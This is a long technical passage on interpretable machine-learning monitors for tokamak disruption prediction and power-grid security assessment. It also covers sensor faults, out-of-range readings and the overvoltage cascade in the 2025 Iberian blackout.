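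The forest also calculates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Every node of a tree has a record of the share of training cases there that were disruptive, and each answer leads to a node with a different share. Suppose that 40% of the cases at the top of a tree were disruptive. The first question is whether density exceeds 80% of the Greenwald limit, and a yes leads to a node with 65%. The voltage is normal, which lowers the share to 55%. A second question about density raises it to 90%. Density has then contributed 25 + 35 = 60 points and voltage −10, and 40 + 60 − 10 = 90. Averaging over all M trees gives

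F(x) = (1/M) Σₘ biasₘ + Σₖ (1/M) Σₘ contribₘ(x, k)

where F(x) is the forest's output for the plasma state x, biasₘ is the starting share in tree m, and contribₘ(x, k) is the total change from questions about feature k.

The contributions always add up to the output, but they depend on the order of the splits. Suppose a tree predicts a disruption only when density and voltage are both high, as they are in a quarter of the training cases. If the tree splits on density first, the share of such cases rises from 25% to 50%, then to 100% after the split on voltage, so density gets 25 points and voltage gets 50. Splitting on voltage first reverses the two numbers, although the rule is the same. SHAP avoids this by averaging over all orders.

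Calculating the disruptivity and the contributions takes about 200 microseconds on both machines. *A Review of Machine Learning Applications to Disruptions* (Rea, Benjamin and colleagues, 2023) reports less than 200 microseconds for DIII-D. Both times are a small fraction of a 30-millisecond warning.

The researchers also used the forest to control the plasma. At DIII-D it triggered a fast shutdown when the disruptivity crossed a preset threshold, and in other tests it triggered gas injection and microwave heating. In another discharge, operators deliberately puffed argon into the plasma, and the contributions of the peaking factors rose as the impurity built up. Another program at DIII-D uses the contributions to adjust the plasma, for example by making it less elongated when elongation is raising the risk. An error in the contributions would then cause the wrong adjustment, so the contributions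 need as much testing as the prediction.

The EAST random forest was trained on about 400 disruptions at high density and a similar amount of data from safe discharges. With a threshold of 0.8, it detected about 92% of disruptions, with a false-alarm rate of about 10% and an average warning time of more than a second. It also triggered gas injection in a few dedicated discharges.

A fixed threshold does not account for how long the danger lasts. Tinguely and colleagues instead converted the disruptivity P into the plasma's chance of survival. If the last T milliseconds before each disruption were labelled dangerous in the training data, the chance of a disruption in a step of s milliseconds is about P × s/T. With a constant disruptivity of 0.5, a T of 50 milliseconds and steps of 1 millisecond, each step carries a 1% risk, and the plasma has about a 60% chance of surviving the next 50 milliseconds.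 In a trial on three C-Mod discharges, the threshold and survival methods both predicted one disruption, and neither gave enough warning of another. In the third discharge, the survival method could have avoided a false alarm.

### Is a forest still readable?

Rea and colleagues call their forest interpretable because it shows how much each input contributed to a prediction, but this does not make the whole rule readable. Maris and colleagues tried forests of up to 100 trees with up to eight questions on a path, and the largest of these can have 25,600 leaves. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each leaf would need more than 4,000 hours to read them all. At DIII-D, the trees produced so many if-then statements that the control software compiled more slowly, so the engineers moved the trees into a separate data file.

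The contributions are better described as post hoc explanations. They are unusually faithful because they come from the forest's own nodes rather than an approximation of it, but each one explains only a single prediction.

Reducing the number of features makes a random forest only slightly easier to interpret. Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable statistical feature engineering for early disruption prediction*, summarized six signals from ADITYA, a small Indian tokamak, with five statistics each and used decision trees to select the best of these features. A forest trained on 1,178 discharges reached an AUC of up to 87% from the first 35 or 40 milliseconds of plasma, and the smaller set of features did about as well as the full set. Experts can check whether the chosen features make sense, but the forest that combines them is still too large to read.

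A monitor can also use several short rules, one for each kind of instability. The 2023 review by Rea and colleagues describes one such rule, a formula for tearing modes, in which the magnetic field lines break and reconnect into islands that let heat escape. DIII-D used it live in 2022 to lower the current and shut a plasma down gently. But false alarms add up across rules. Five independent rules, each with a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, would together stop 11% of stable discharges.

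### Neural networks in live use

Neural networks can use information that a short rule leaves out, such as how signals change over time. Bürli, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent and Accurate Plasma State Monitoring at JET*, compared networks on 520 discharges that experts had checked. Networks that received a sequence of measurements predicted disruptions significantly better than networks that judged each moment separately, which is how the power laws and the DIII-D forest work.

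Camera images can also help predict disruptions. In *Hierarchical Multi-to-Single-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Disruption Prediction in EAST*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on images and signals together, then used it to train a smaller one that needs only the signals. The smaller network has 30 million parameters and runs in 3.75 milliseconds.

| Predictor | Tested on | Disruptions caught | False alarms |
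|---|---|---|---|
| EAST forest | High-density discharges | About 92% | About 10% |
| EAST network with images | Saved discharges | 24 of 24 | 2 of 73 |
| EAST network with signals only | Saved discharges | 22 of 24 | 2 of 73 |
| EXL-50U network | Live discharges | 42 of 51 | 18 of 109 |

The EAST networks have the best figures, but they were tested on different discharges than the forest was, so the figures are not directly comparable. A perfect score on only 24 disruptions is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 86%.

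The EXL-50U result is more informative about daily operation because Zhou and colleagues fixed the network and its alarm rule before running it on 160 later discharges. The network reads eight signals every millisecond, and the delay from sensor to command stayed below a millisecond in all but 3 of 10,000 measurements. That was fast enough, but the network missed 18% of disruptions, and 30% of its alarms were false.

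The false-alarm rate rose from 7.2% in earlier tests on shuffled discharges to 16.5% in live use. Zhou and colleagues point out that shuffling mixes discharges from different periods, which makes the test data look more like the training data. A readable rule tested on shuffled discharges could have the same problem. In a separate discharge, they also showed that injected gas makes the plasma lose its heat within about 5 milliseconds, but they do not say that the network triggered the valve.

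Elsewhere, networks have helped avoid instabilities. On J-TEXT, another Chinese tokamak, a network closes the fuel valve when it predicts a density-limit disruption, with an average warning time of 40 milliseconds. *Interpreting AI for Fusion* (Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues, 2025) describes using a network at DIII-D to predict tearing modes and redirect the microwave heating before they formed. Its predictions were right in 9 of 11 discharges. In three of them, the plasma stayed free of tearing modes under conditions that had produced one before.

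Farre-Kaga and colleagues argue that forests sacrifice accuracy for partial interpretability, and that it is better to keep the network and explain it afterwards with Shapley values, the method behind SHAP. Their own explanations show a weakness of this approach. The network in the experiment used heating power and other settings that made the explanations hard to interpret, so they explained a second network without those inputs. The second network had a similar AUC (82%, compared with 85%), but it had not controlled the heating.

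### Predicting disruptions on a new machine

All these predictors learned from disruptions, which a new reactor must keep rare. The EAST forest needed about 400 disruptions. A power plant with one disruption a month would take 33 years to collect that many, and on ITER a single unmitigated disruption at full power could be catastrophic. The first predictor for a new reactor therefore has to learn mostly from other machines' data.

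Maris and colleagues tested this by training their models without data from DIII-D and then applying them to that machine, as the last column of the large table shows. The power law had the lowest false alarm rate, at 2.0%, compared with 5.6% for the network and 10.3% for the forest. In this test, the power law had reduced to a fixed limit on collisionality alone. Forests are at a disadvantage on a new machine because they cannot extrapolate trends beyond their training data.

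However, DIII-D was only a small step from the training data, which included the similarly sized ASDEX Upgrade. DIII-D's ring has a radius of 1.67 metres, compared with 1.60 for ASDEX Upgrade and 6.2 for ITER. The comparison also sets each model's threshold to catch 95% of DIII-D's density limits. On a new machine, nobody would know that threshold until some density limits had occurred.

Training a random forest on a machine's own data may not be enough for it to predict disruptions well. Montes (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Prediction and Avoidance of Disruptions in Tokamak Plasmas*, found that a forest predicted disruptions less well on C-Mod than on DIII-D and EAST. C-Mod was small and its plasmas changed quickly, which left less time for warning signs. This seems a more likely reason than poor transfer between machines, because the C-Mod forest that Tinguely and colleagues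 used was trained on C-Mod discharges. ITER's plasmas should change more slowly than C-Mod's.

Researchers can train a model for a new machine on that machine's low-performance discharges and high-performance discharges from another machine. The 2023 review by Rea and colleagues describes a neural network trained this way, on data from DIII-D and EAST, as a candidate for triggering mitigation on ITER or SPARC.

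Some networks also estimate their own uncertainty, which can reveal when a plasma is unlike the training data. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) applies such a network to C-Mod and SPARC to predict how quickly a plasma would drift vertically out of control. The network reported high uncertainty in most of the dangerous cases it missed, so a monitor could catch them. But it reported low uncertainty in 11% of the misses for SPARC, and the paper concludes that the network cannot be the only safety barrier.

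The rule νβq requires less data from a new machine, because theory gives its exponents and only the threshold has to be found. Operators could estimate the threshold from early, low-current discharges, where disruptions do less damage, but they would then have to assume that it also holds at full power.

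## Decision trees for power-grid security

Grid operators, like the designers of a new tokamak, have few real disasters to learn from, but they can simulate thousands and train a decision tree on the results. The tree then estimates, within a hundredth of a second, whether the grid would survive a potential fault.

### What dynamic security assessment checks

A grid is secure if it can lose a line or a generator without interrupting the supply. Static security assessment checks that voltages and line flows would be within their limits once the grid had settled after the loss. Dynamic security assessment checks whether the grid would reach that settled state. Generators normally turn in step, but a short circuit makes some of them speed up relative to others. If they drift too far apart, they lose synchronism, and the disconnections that follow can spread into a blackout.

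The dynamic check is hard, so operators often tighten the static limits instead, according to *Selecting decision trees for power system security assessment* (Bugaje, Cremer and colleagues, 2021). This costs money because the grid then runs further from its real limits than it needs to.

A full check solves the equations of every generator in small time steps, once for each possible fault. In *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model*, Arowolo, Yang and Cremer (2026) use 0.2 seconds per simulation for the IEEE 68-bus system, a standard test model (a bus is a junction where lines, generators and loads meet). The French transmission grid has 1,886 buses, and Bugaje and colleagues used data covering 1,980 possible faults on it. Even at 0.2 seconds each, one processor would need 6.6 minutes to check all these faults for a single operating condition (one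 combination of loads, generator outputs and voltages). The real time is longer, because a single data point for the French grid took 56 seconds on a computer cluster.

Demand and wind keep changing, and Geeganage (2016) warns in *Application of energy-based power system features for dynamic security assessment* that slow calculations give obsolete results. More processors help, but operators also want to compare many possible plans for the coming hours, which requires more calculations.

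This kind of monitor warns operators minutes to hours ahead but does not disconnect equipment. If a fault occurs, protective relays disconnect the faulty equipment. An insecure condition the tree misses therefore leads to a blackout only if a relevant fault occurs while that condition lasts.

### Growing and reading a tree

Engineers first need examples of both secure and insecure conditions. Cremer, Konstantelos and Strbac point out in *Optimized operation rules for imbalanced classes* that records of past operation contain almost only secure ones. Engineers therefore generate artificial conditions from a statistical model. Bugaje and colleagues generated 12,000 conditions for the 68-bus system and simulated 22 faults in each, a total of 264,000 simulations. They labelled a condition unstable if the angles of any two generators differed by more than 180° during the 10 simulated seconds.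 They trained a separate tree for each fault, because different faults endanger the grid in different conditions.

The training program looks for the question that best separates secure conditions from insecure ones. It usually measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity:

G = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

where p is the share of secure conditions in the group. G is 0 if all conditions have the same label and 0.5 if half are secure. Suppose a city imports power over one long line, and engineers have simulated the loss of a generator in 100 conditions, of which 60 turned out secure. The impurity is 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48. The program compares two possible first questions:

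| Question | If yes | If no | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the line carry more than 500 MW? | 15 secure, 35 insecure (0.42) | 45 secure, 5 insecure (0.18) | 0.30 |
| Is the city's voltage below 98% of normal? | 28 secure, 22 insecure (0.49) | 32 secure, 18 insecure (0.46) | 0.48 |

The voltage question hardly helps, so the program chooses the line flow and then repeats the search within each group. Among the 50 conditions with a high flow, suppose the best question is whether the city's own power station produces at least 200 MW. A yes leads to 13 secure conditions and 1 insecure one, a no to 2 secure and 34 insecure. If the program stops there, the tree is:

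- Does the line carry more than 500 MW?
  - No: secure.
  - Yes: does the city's power station produce at least 200 MW?
    - Yes: secure.
    - No: insecure.

This tree misses 6 of the 40 insecure conditions and raises 2 false alarms. After an alarm, the operator can follow the path back up from the insecure leaf to find a remedy, which is either to run the power station at 200 MW or to reduce the flow to 500 MW.

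That advice is sound only if the quantity in the question affects stability. A tree learns which readings accompany insecure conditions, and some of those readings may be symptoms rather than causes. In the 68-bus studies, the sampled loads tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.75, so an operator who changes one quantity alone can move the grid into a condition that rarely occurs in the training data.

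### Rules inside the dispatch calculation

Operators calculate how much each power station should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost. Cremer, Konstantelos and colleagues (2018), in *Sample-Derived Disjunctive Rules for Secure Power System Operation*, add a tree to this calculation by turning its secure leaves into constraints. In the example, let f be the flow on the line, which can carry at most 800 MW, and g the output of the city's power station. The variables z₁ and z₂ can only be 0 or 1, and they select one of the two secure leaves:

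z₁ + z₂ = 1

f ≤ 500z₁ + 800z₂

g ≥ 200z₂

If z₁ is 1, the flow must stay at or below 500 MW and the power station may produce any amount. If z₂ is 1, the line can be full but the station must produce at least 200 MW. The program finds the cheapest plan that meets the conditions of either leaf. Earlier methods solved a separate problem for every secure leaf, or for every combination of leaves if each fault had its own tree. Ten trees with four secure leaves each would give more than a million combinations. Cremer and colleagues avoid solving so many problems by putting all the leaves into one calculation and training one tree for all faults.

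A decision tree that predicts security accurately can still be a bad constraint for an optimiser. The cheapest plan usually lies exactly on a limit set by the tree, such as a flow of 500 MW, and the tree's errors tend to lie near that limit. In an illustration by Cremer and colleagues, a region labelled secure contains 26 conditions, 2 of them mislabelled, which is an error rate of 7.7%. But the local error rate is 100% at one corner of the region, where the optimiser may well place the grid.

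The proposed remedy is a safety margin that moves the boundary into the secure region, for example from 500 to 480 MW. The reported cost is only marginally higher than that of an ideal calculation. However, the test used a 39-bus system with a simplified steady-state model, so it does not show that the margin would keep generators synchronized.

Using the tree as a constraint also makes it part of the controller, so it can no longer serve as an independent monitor of the same plan. An operator could restore some independence by running the full simulation on the chosen plan, which takes far less time than simulating thousands of candidates.

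### How deep a tree needs to be

In *From Optimization-Based Machine Learning to Interpretable Security Rules for Operation*, Cremer, Konstantelos and Strbac (2019) measured how hard a tree is to read by its depth, the largest number of questions on any path. The usual training program adds one question at a time and never changes it afterward. Cremer and colleagues instead chose all the questions of a shallow tree together, which takes more computing but gave better trees on the 68-bus system. The trees were better even when trained on a much smaller database, which saved 80% of the computing.

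Bugaje and colleagues trained ordinary decision trees with depths from 1 to 20 for each of their 22 faults. They compared the trees by F1 score, which combines the share of "secure" predictions that are right with the share of secure conditions that the tree recognizes. A tree of depth 3, with 7 questions and 8 leaves, scored 0.96. A tree of depth 9, with about 50 of each, scored 0.975. Trees deeper than 9 began to fit noise in the training data, and none of the best trees was that deep.

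The shallow tree's F1 is only slightly lower, but F1 is a poor guide to safety. If 90% of conditions are secure, a tree that never raises an alarm has an F1 of 0.95 for the secure class. An assessor needs to know what share of insecure conditions each tree misses.

Even shallow trees take a long time to review when there are many of them. At ten minutes per leaf, the reading speed assumed earlier for the Belle II trees, a reviewer would need 80 minutes for a tree with 8 leaves. Reviewing one such tree for each of the 1,980 faults on the French grid would take about 2,600 hours, or 16,500 hours if each tree had 50 leaves.

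*Sparse Oblique Decision Tree for Power System Security Rules Extraction and Embedding* (2020) proposes trees whose questions combine a few measurements. In the example of the city, one question could be whether the line flow minus the local station's output exceeds 300 MW. An ordinary tree would need a series of single-measurement questions to approximate that boundary. Combining measurements therefore reduces the number of leaves, which also makes the dispatch calculation easier. But each question takes longer to understand, and one that combined twenty measurements would be too hard to interpret.

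### Choosing a tree when errors have different costs

A false alarm on a grid makes dispatch more expensive, while a missed insecure condition can cause a blackout. Bugaje and colleagues assumed that a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm. That ratio can be reasonable because the cost of a blackout has to be multiplied by the chance that the fault occurs. If a blackout costs 10,000 times as much as a dispatch change and the fault has a 1 in 5,000 chance of occurring in the next hour, the ratio is 2 to 1. The operator should then act when the probability of insecurity exceeds 33%, by the alarm-level rule given earlier. A storm that makes the fault ten times as likely raises the ratio to 20 to 1 and lowers the alarm level to about 5%.

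When Bugaje and colleagues ignored costs, the trees missed more insecure conditions for faults where such conditions were rare. Moving the threshold reduced the misses considerably, but they remained more common for those faults. Bugaje and colleagues attribute this to the small number of insecure examples.

Their published formula may have contributed. It multiplies the cost of misclassifying each class by that class's share of conditions, which is correct for a tree trained on equal numbers of secure and insecure conditions. If the tree's scores already reflect the real shares, the formula counts them twice. For example, if 90% of conditions are secure and missing an insecure condition has twice the cost of a false alarm, the tree would call a condition secure at a score of 0.18, when it should require 0.67.

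They then selected trees for low cost, accuracy and small size. These trees averaged 30 nodes and 96.0% accuracy, compared with 54 nodes and 96.4% when they selected for accuracy alone. The paper describes this 44% reduction in nodes as an 80% increase in interpretability.

One comparison also tested the effect of the operator misjudging the cost ratio by 20%. The table gives the cost of errors as a percentage of the cost of getting every case wrong.

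| Error in the cost ratio | Tree of depth 4 | Tree of depth 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −20% | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| None | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| +20% | 3.5 | 3.3 |

Bugaje and colleagues prefer the depth-4 tree because its cost rises by only 13% in the last row, compared with 18% for the deeper tree. But the deeper tree has the lower cost in every row, so an operator who cared about cost would choose it. The better argument for the depth-4 tree is that people can read it more easily.

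### When the network or the data changes

A grid's layout changes whenever a line goes out for maintenance, and a tree trained on the old layout may no longer be accurate. Simulations by Arowolo and colleagues show how much a single line can affect stability. They simulated short circuits at bus 54 of the 68-bus system, and protection ended each one by disconnecting a line. The grid stayed stable in 90% of conditions when protection disconnected the line to bus 55, but in only 52% when it disconnected the line to bus 53.

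The remedy is to train a new tree. For the French grid, training took 2.4 seconds on a laptop, but generating the training data took 260 hours on the cluster. Operators can prepare trees in advance for planned outages, but there are too many combinations of lines that might be out of service to prepare a tree for each one.

Arowolo and colleagues tried to reduce the number of simulations needed by using TabPFN, a neural network trained once on 100 million artificial tables. It takes labelled examples as input and uses them to classify new cases without further training. At 0.2 seconds per simulation, an operator could produce 120 new examples for each of the 22 faults in about nine minutes. That is fast enough to follow many network changes, but with that many examples TabPFN recognized only 81% of insecure conditions on average.

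They also tested faults that were absent from the examples. To help the network relate a new fault to known ones, they described each fault's location by its electrical distance from eight reference buses. The distance between buses i and j is

d = |zᵢᵢ + zⱼⱼ − zᵢⱼ − zⱼᵢ|

where the z values come from the grid's impedance matrix, which describes how a current at one bus affects the voltage at another. A second set of eight numbers described how the distances changed once protection had disconnected a line. With this description and ten labelled examples of the new fault, TabPFN did as well as the best transfer-learning model, which needed fully labelled data. The description helped much less when the new fault was at a bus where no earlier fault had occurred.

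A tree can also change when a few simulations are added to its training data, even if the grid stays the same. Flows on neighbouring lines often rise together, so questions about two different lines may separate the data almost equally well. The extra simulations can then change which question comes first, and because every later question depends on the first, the whole tree may look different. The new tree may be about as accurate as the old one, but the reviewer has to read it again, and it may miss different conditions than the old one did.

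A random forest is steadier than a single tree, but it is too large to read and does not always perform better. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a single tree and a forest both learned to imitate a more complex controller, and the tree controlled a simulated grid as well as the forest did. The tree still allowed a severe overload in one scenario, and the paper recommends hard limits on its actions and a conservative fallback for unfamiliar conditions.

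### Trees against newer networks

With plenty of data, opaque models now detect more insecure conditions than a single decision tree. Arowolo and colleagues compared TabPFN with six other models, including a decision tree, boosted trees and a graph network, which also takes the grid's layout as input. With 12,000 examples per fault, a transformer (a type of deep network) detected 97.9% of insecure conditions, an SVM with a curved boundary 97.5% and TabPFN 96.4%. The other models, including the decision tree, detected fewer.

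Simple rules probably did better at the density limit in tokamaks than on the grid because of the choice of features. The grid models received 272 raw values, four for each bus, and a tree that tests only one value at a time needs many splits to describe a pattern that spreads across the network. As with the cavity waveforms, a few well-chosen features might narrow the gap.

Comparing these results with the 2021 ones cannot settle the matter, although both use the 68-bus system. Arowolo and colleagues called a condition unstable only when two generators were at least 360° apart, twice the limit that Bugaje and colleagues used, so the same simulation could count as stable in one study and unstable in the other.

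Graph networks should in principle cope better with a changing layout. *PowerGNN* (2025) describes early results in security assessment as promising but the field as still new. In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Power Grid Fault Detection*, Bosso, Chang and colleagues (2025) report that graph networks are very good at locating short circuits, which is a different task from security assessment, but need post hoc explanations. In Arowolo and colleagues' tests, the graph network did worse on unfamiliar faults than TabPFN with electrical distances.

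The new models also detect insecure conditions less reliably when they are rare. A single TabPFN model covering all 22 faults detected 90% of insecure conditions on average, but only 59% for the fault where 1% of conditions were insecure.

### From simulation to the control room

All these error rates, including those for the French grid, come from simulations. They measure how well a model reproduces the simulator's results. If the simulator describes generators or loads incorrectly, every tree trained on its results would learn the same error.

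Utilities have long been interested in decision trees. In the thesis *Machine learning approaches to power system security assessment*, Wehenkel thanks colleagues at Électricité de France and Hydro-Québec for information about practice, but this does not show that either company used a tree to run its grid. Arowolo and colleagues write that operators prefer a separate classifier for each fault, but that poor performance after network changes is a key obstacle to practical adoption.

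In *A review of machine learning applications in power system protection* (2024), Porawagamage, Dharmapala and colleagues judge that machine learning in grid protection and control is still in its early stages. Protection engineers traditionally value simplicity because each added component could cause a failure. The review suggests confining a complex model to a bounded region of well-understood physical quantities and adding it on top of a simpler protection rule.

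## How simple monitors cope with bad sensors, changed conditions and attack

A simple monitor can fail to trip when a sensor fails, when the plant enters unfamiliar conditions or when someone tampers with the equipment, although engineers often expect it to keep working. This can happen even with the advantages of a rule that has one input: bad readings from other sensors can't affect it, engineers can work out in advance how it will respond to readings nobody has recorded before, and after a wrong decision they can find the reading and the threshold responsible.

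### Readings outside the training range

Suppose engineers fit four monitors to records from a water-cooled magnet. In these records, the coil temperature T ranges from 20 to 95 °C and the water flow F from 15 to 30 litres a minute, and the coil never overheated when the flow was above 25. All four monitors classify the records correctly. The table shows how they respond to a coil at 120 °C, first with a normal flow and then with a flow reading of 100 litres a minute because a pipe has burst just after the meter.

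| Monitor | Trips if | 120 °C, flow 20 | 120 °C, flow 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | T > 80 | Trips | Trips |
| Linear rule | T − F > 60 | Trips | Keeps running |
| Tree | F ≤ 25 and T > 80 | Trips | Keeps running |
| Tiny neural network | max(0, T − 70) − 1.5 × max(0, T − 90) > 10 | Keeps running | Keeps running |

The linear rule raises the permitted temperature by 1 °C for each extra litre a minute of flow, without limit, so at 100 litres a minute it would let the coil reach 160 °C. The tree gives every reading beyond the records the same answer as its outermost leaf. The network has two units, and the output of each is zero up to a certain temperature and rises steadily above it. The network's score climbs to 20 at 90 °C and then falls, so the monitor no longer trips above 110 °C. Training did not correct this because no coil in the records was hotter than 95 °C.

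A careful reader can spot the network's mistake because it has only two units. Nobody could see where the score turns down in a network with thousands of units, although for some networks it could be proved whether it does. The linear rule and the tree are predictable, but a reviewer still has to think of a burst pipe to notice that they get it wrong. Extrapolation sometimes works well. For example, the one-line density rule for fusion plasmas kept its false alarms low on a tokamak outside its training data.

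As a simple precaution, a monitor can store the lowest and highest training value of each input and trip, or call for help, when a reading falls outside that range. This takes two comparisons per input and works with any model. It does not catch new combinations of readings that are each within range, such as a coil at 90 °C with a flow of 30 when the training records never contained the two together.

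### A thermometer that drifts

A faulty sensor can also give readings that look normal. Suppose a monitor trips the magnet when its outgoing cooling water exceeds 80 °C, and the thermometer's reading drifts downward by 0.5 °C a week. After 40 weeks it reads 20 °C too low, so water at 99 °C shows as 79 °C and the magnet keeps running, even though the threshold is still correct and the electronics still work. Upward drift would soon cause a false trip and prompt someone to check the thermometer, but downward drift gives no sign before an accident.

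Three more measurements would reveal the problem. The water's outlet temperature should be about

outlet temperature = inlet temperature + 14.3 × P / F

where P is the heat from the coil in kilowatts and F is the flow in litres a minute. With an inlet at 25 °C, 60 kilowatts and 20 litres a minute, the outlet should be at 68 °C. If a second check raises an alarm when the reading differs from this figure by more than 5 °C, it does so after ten weeks, while the magnet would still trip at a true temperature of about 85 °C.

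More inputs help only if the model compares them. A model that adds up weighted readings to get a danger score would produce a lower score as the thermometer drifted. The extra sensors can also fail. If each of the four has a 2% chance of developing a fault in a year, the chance that at least one does is 7.8%. The mismatch does not show which sensor is wrong, because a flow meter that reads 13% too high produces the same 5 °C difference. It is therefore better to use the comparison to call a technician and the threshold to trip the magnet.

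Learned models can make such comparisons too, but tests of them may be too easy. Paul, Vijayshankar and Macwan (2024), in *Demystifying Cyberattacks*, trained boosted trees to detect false data from a solar installation. The trees received the forecast power, the measured power and the control setting of two inverters, which convert the panels' output to alternating current. The researchers corrupted the data by changing random values, for example multiplying them by five, and deleting others. The trees misclassified only 2 of 1,452 test cases and had an AUC of 100%. The researchers treat this AUC with caution because it may come from overfitting or from test information leaking into the training data.

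A simple range check might also catch a value five times too high. The test did not include slow drift. Both errors were false alarms among only 84 normal cases, a rate of 2.4%. That would be far too high in a plant where nearly all the data is normal.

### Missing and slow data in grid protection

Researchers have run more detailed tests on power-grid protection. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Data Sparsity on Machine Learning for Fault Detection*, wrote that nobody had systematically measured how missing data affects learned fault detection in transmission grids. Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization*, then extended the tests to identifying the type of a short circuit and locating it on the line.

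The researchers simulated 9,023 faults on a 90-kilovolt grid with three substations. Eight relays measured the current and voltage in each of the three phases (the conductors of an alternating-current line), which gave 48 signals. The researchers used two small neural networks, each with two hidden layers. One identified which of ten types of short circuit had occurred, if any, and the other estimated the fault's position. Each network received 50 milliseconds of all the signals at a time, or 15,360 values. The researchers then removed parts of the data.

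| Data removed | F1 score for fault type | Average location error (% of line length) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 7.8 |
| All currents | 0.99 | 13.4 |
| All voltages | 0.99 | 20.6 |
| One phase | 0.85–0.87 | About 9.8 |
| One substation | About 0.99 | 9.2–15.9 |
| All signals for 5 to 20 ms | About 0.99 | 7.5–7.7 |
| 15 of every 16 samples | 0.985 | 8.2 |
| 63 of every 64 samples | 0.894 | 14.7 |

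Which signals were missing mattered more than how many. The classifier did as well as before without voltages, which made up half its signals, but its score fell by 12–14% when it lost one phase, a third of its signals, because it identifies faults by comparing the phases. Locating faults depended on voltage and on the middle substation, and losing that substation doubled the location error. Losing any single relay near it made almost no difference, presumably because neighbouring relays supplied similar information. A test that removes one sensor at a time can therefore miss the damage from a failure that removes several at once.

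These results provide little direct evidence about safety. The F1 score penalizes the network about as much for missing a short circuit as for misidentifying its type, although a relay would still disconnect the line if only the type were wrong. The tests covered missing and infrequent data but not noise or drift, where the readings are present but wrong. Oelhaf and colleagues do not make clear whether they retrained the network for each kind of data loss, but the unchanged score without any voltages suggests that they did. If so, a network trained on complete data could do much worse when its voltage signals suddenly disappear.

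The study also does not show whether simpler models hold up better, since it tested only this one kind of network. Oelhaf and colleagues describe the network's compact design as favouring interpretability, but with 15,360 inputs, even ten neurons in the first layer would need 153,600 weights, too many for anyone to read as a rule.

A conventional distance relay is a useful comparison. In simplified form, it calculates how far away a fault is from

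distance = V / (I × z)

where V is the voltage, I the current and z the line's impedance per kilometre. Take a 50-kilometre line with 0.4 ohms per kilometre. During a fault, 10 kilovolts and 1,000 amperes give a distance of 25 kilometres, so the relay trips. In normal operation, 52 kilovolts and 500 amperes give 260 kilometres, far beyond the end of the line. If the voltage signal fails and reads zero, the distance is also zero and the relay disconnects a healthy line. If the current signal fails instead, the distance becomes infinite and the relay misses every fault.

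The simple rule may cope far worse than the network with losing a signal, but an engineer can work out both failures from its formula and add a check for each. For example, if the voltage reading vanishes while the current stays the same, the voltage sensor is probably broken, because a real short circuit would normally make the current jump.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 at 12:33, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026). Simple protection rules at power plants and substations played a large part in the collapse. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts for the official investigation (*28 April 2025 Blackout*, 2026).

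An overvoltage relay disconnects equipment when the voltage exceeds a threshold, to prevent damage. Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby. The plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. When a relay disconnected a plant, the absorption stopped and the voltage rose for all the others.

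The table below shows the main losses before the grid collapsed. The megawatt figures in its last three rows come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Most of the other details come from Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025), which summarizes the panel's earlier factual report.

| Time | What disconnected | Generation lost | What investigators knew in October 2025 |
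|---|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Small wind and solar plants | 208 MW | Cause unknown |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada | 355 MW | Overvoltage relay on its 220 kV side; main grid at 417.9 kV |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz | 727 MW | Cause unknown; main grid at 435.4 kV, though the trip may have affected the reading |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces | 928 MW | Overvoltage relays in some cases, mostly unknown |

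The Spanish and Portuguese grids lost synchronism with the rest of the European grid at 12:33:19, and their last link to France disconnected five seconds later. By March 2026, the panel had described the whole sequence as a cascade of overvoltage disconnections.

Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, but plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the margin was 5 kV at most and zero for some plants. Portugal's upper limit was 420 kV. The panel also found that some Spanish plants had trip thresholds below the required level, and that some relays tripped immediately, without a delay to let brief spikes pass.

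The Granada transformer disconnected while the main grid was 17 kV below 435 kV. Its relay measured the voltage on the other side of the transformer, which also depends on the transformer's adjustable ratio. For example, if operators set the ratio to give 235 kV when the main grid is at 385 kV, and the main grid rises to 417.9 kV before anyone adjusts the ratio, the other side reaches 255 kV. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) suggests this explanation for an incident earlier that morning, when two railway transformers disconnected after a rapid voltage rise although the main grid was within its limits. Red Eléctrica ran the Spanish grid, so it had an interest in pointing to other companies' equipment. But the panel also found that some relays measured voltage away from the plant's connection to the grid, according to Enlit's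 *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026).

Readable rules can produce such a cascade even when every relay works as designed. Suppose five plants each hold the voltage down by 3 kV, and their relays trip at 420, 423, 426, 429 and 432 kV. If the voltage reaches 421 kV, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 424 kV. That disconnects the second plant, and so on until all five are disconnected and the voltage is 436 kV. If the other four relays had been set to 435 kV, the cascade would have stopped after one plant. But giving all five relays the same setting is also dangerous when the grid runs close to it. With all five at 435 kV and the grid at 434 kV, a rise of 2 kV would disconnect every plant at once.

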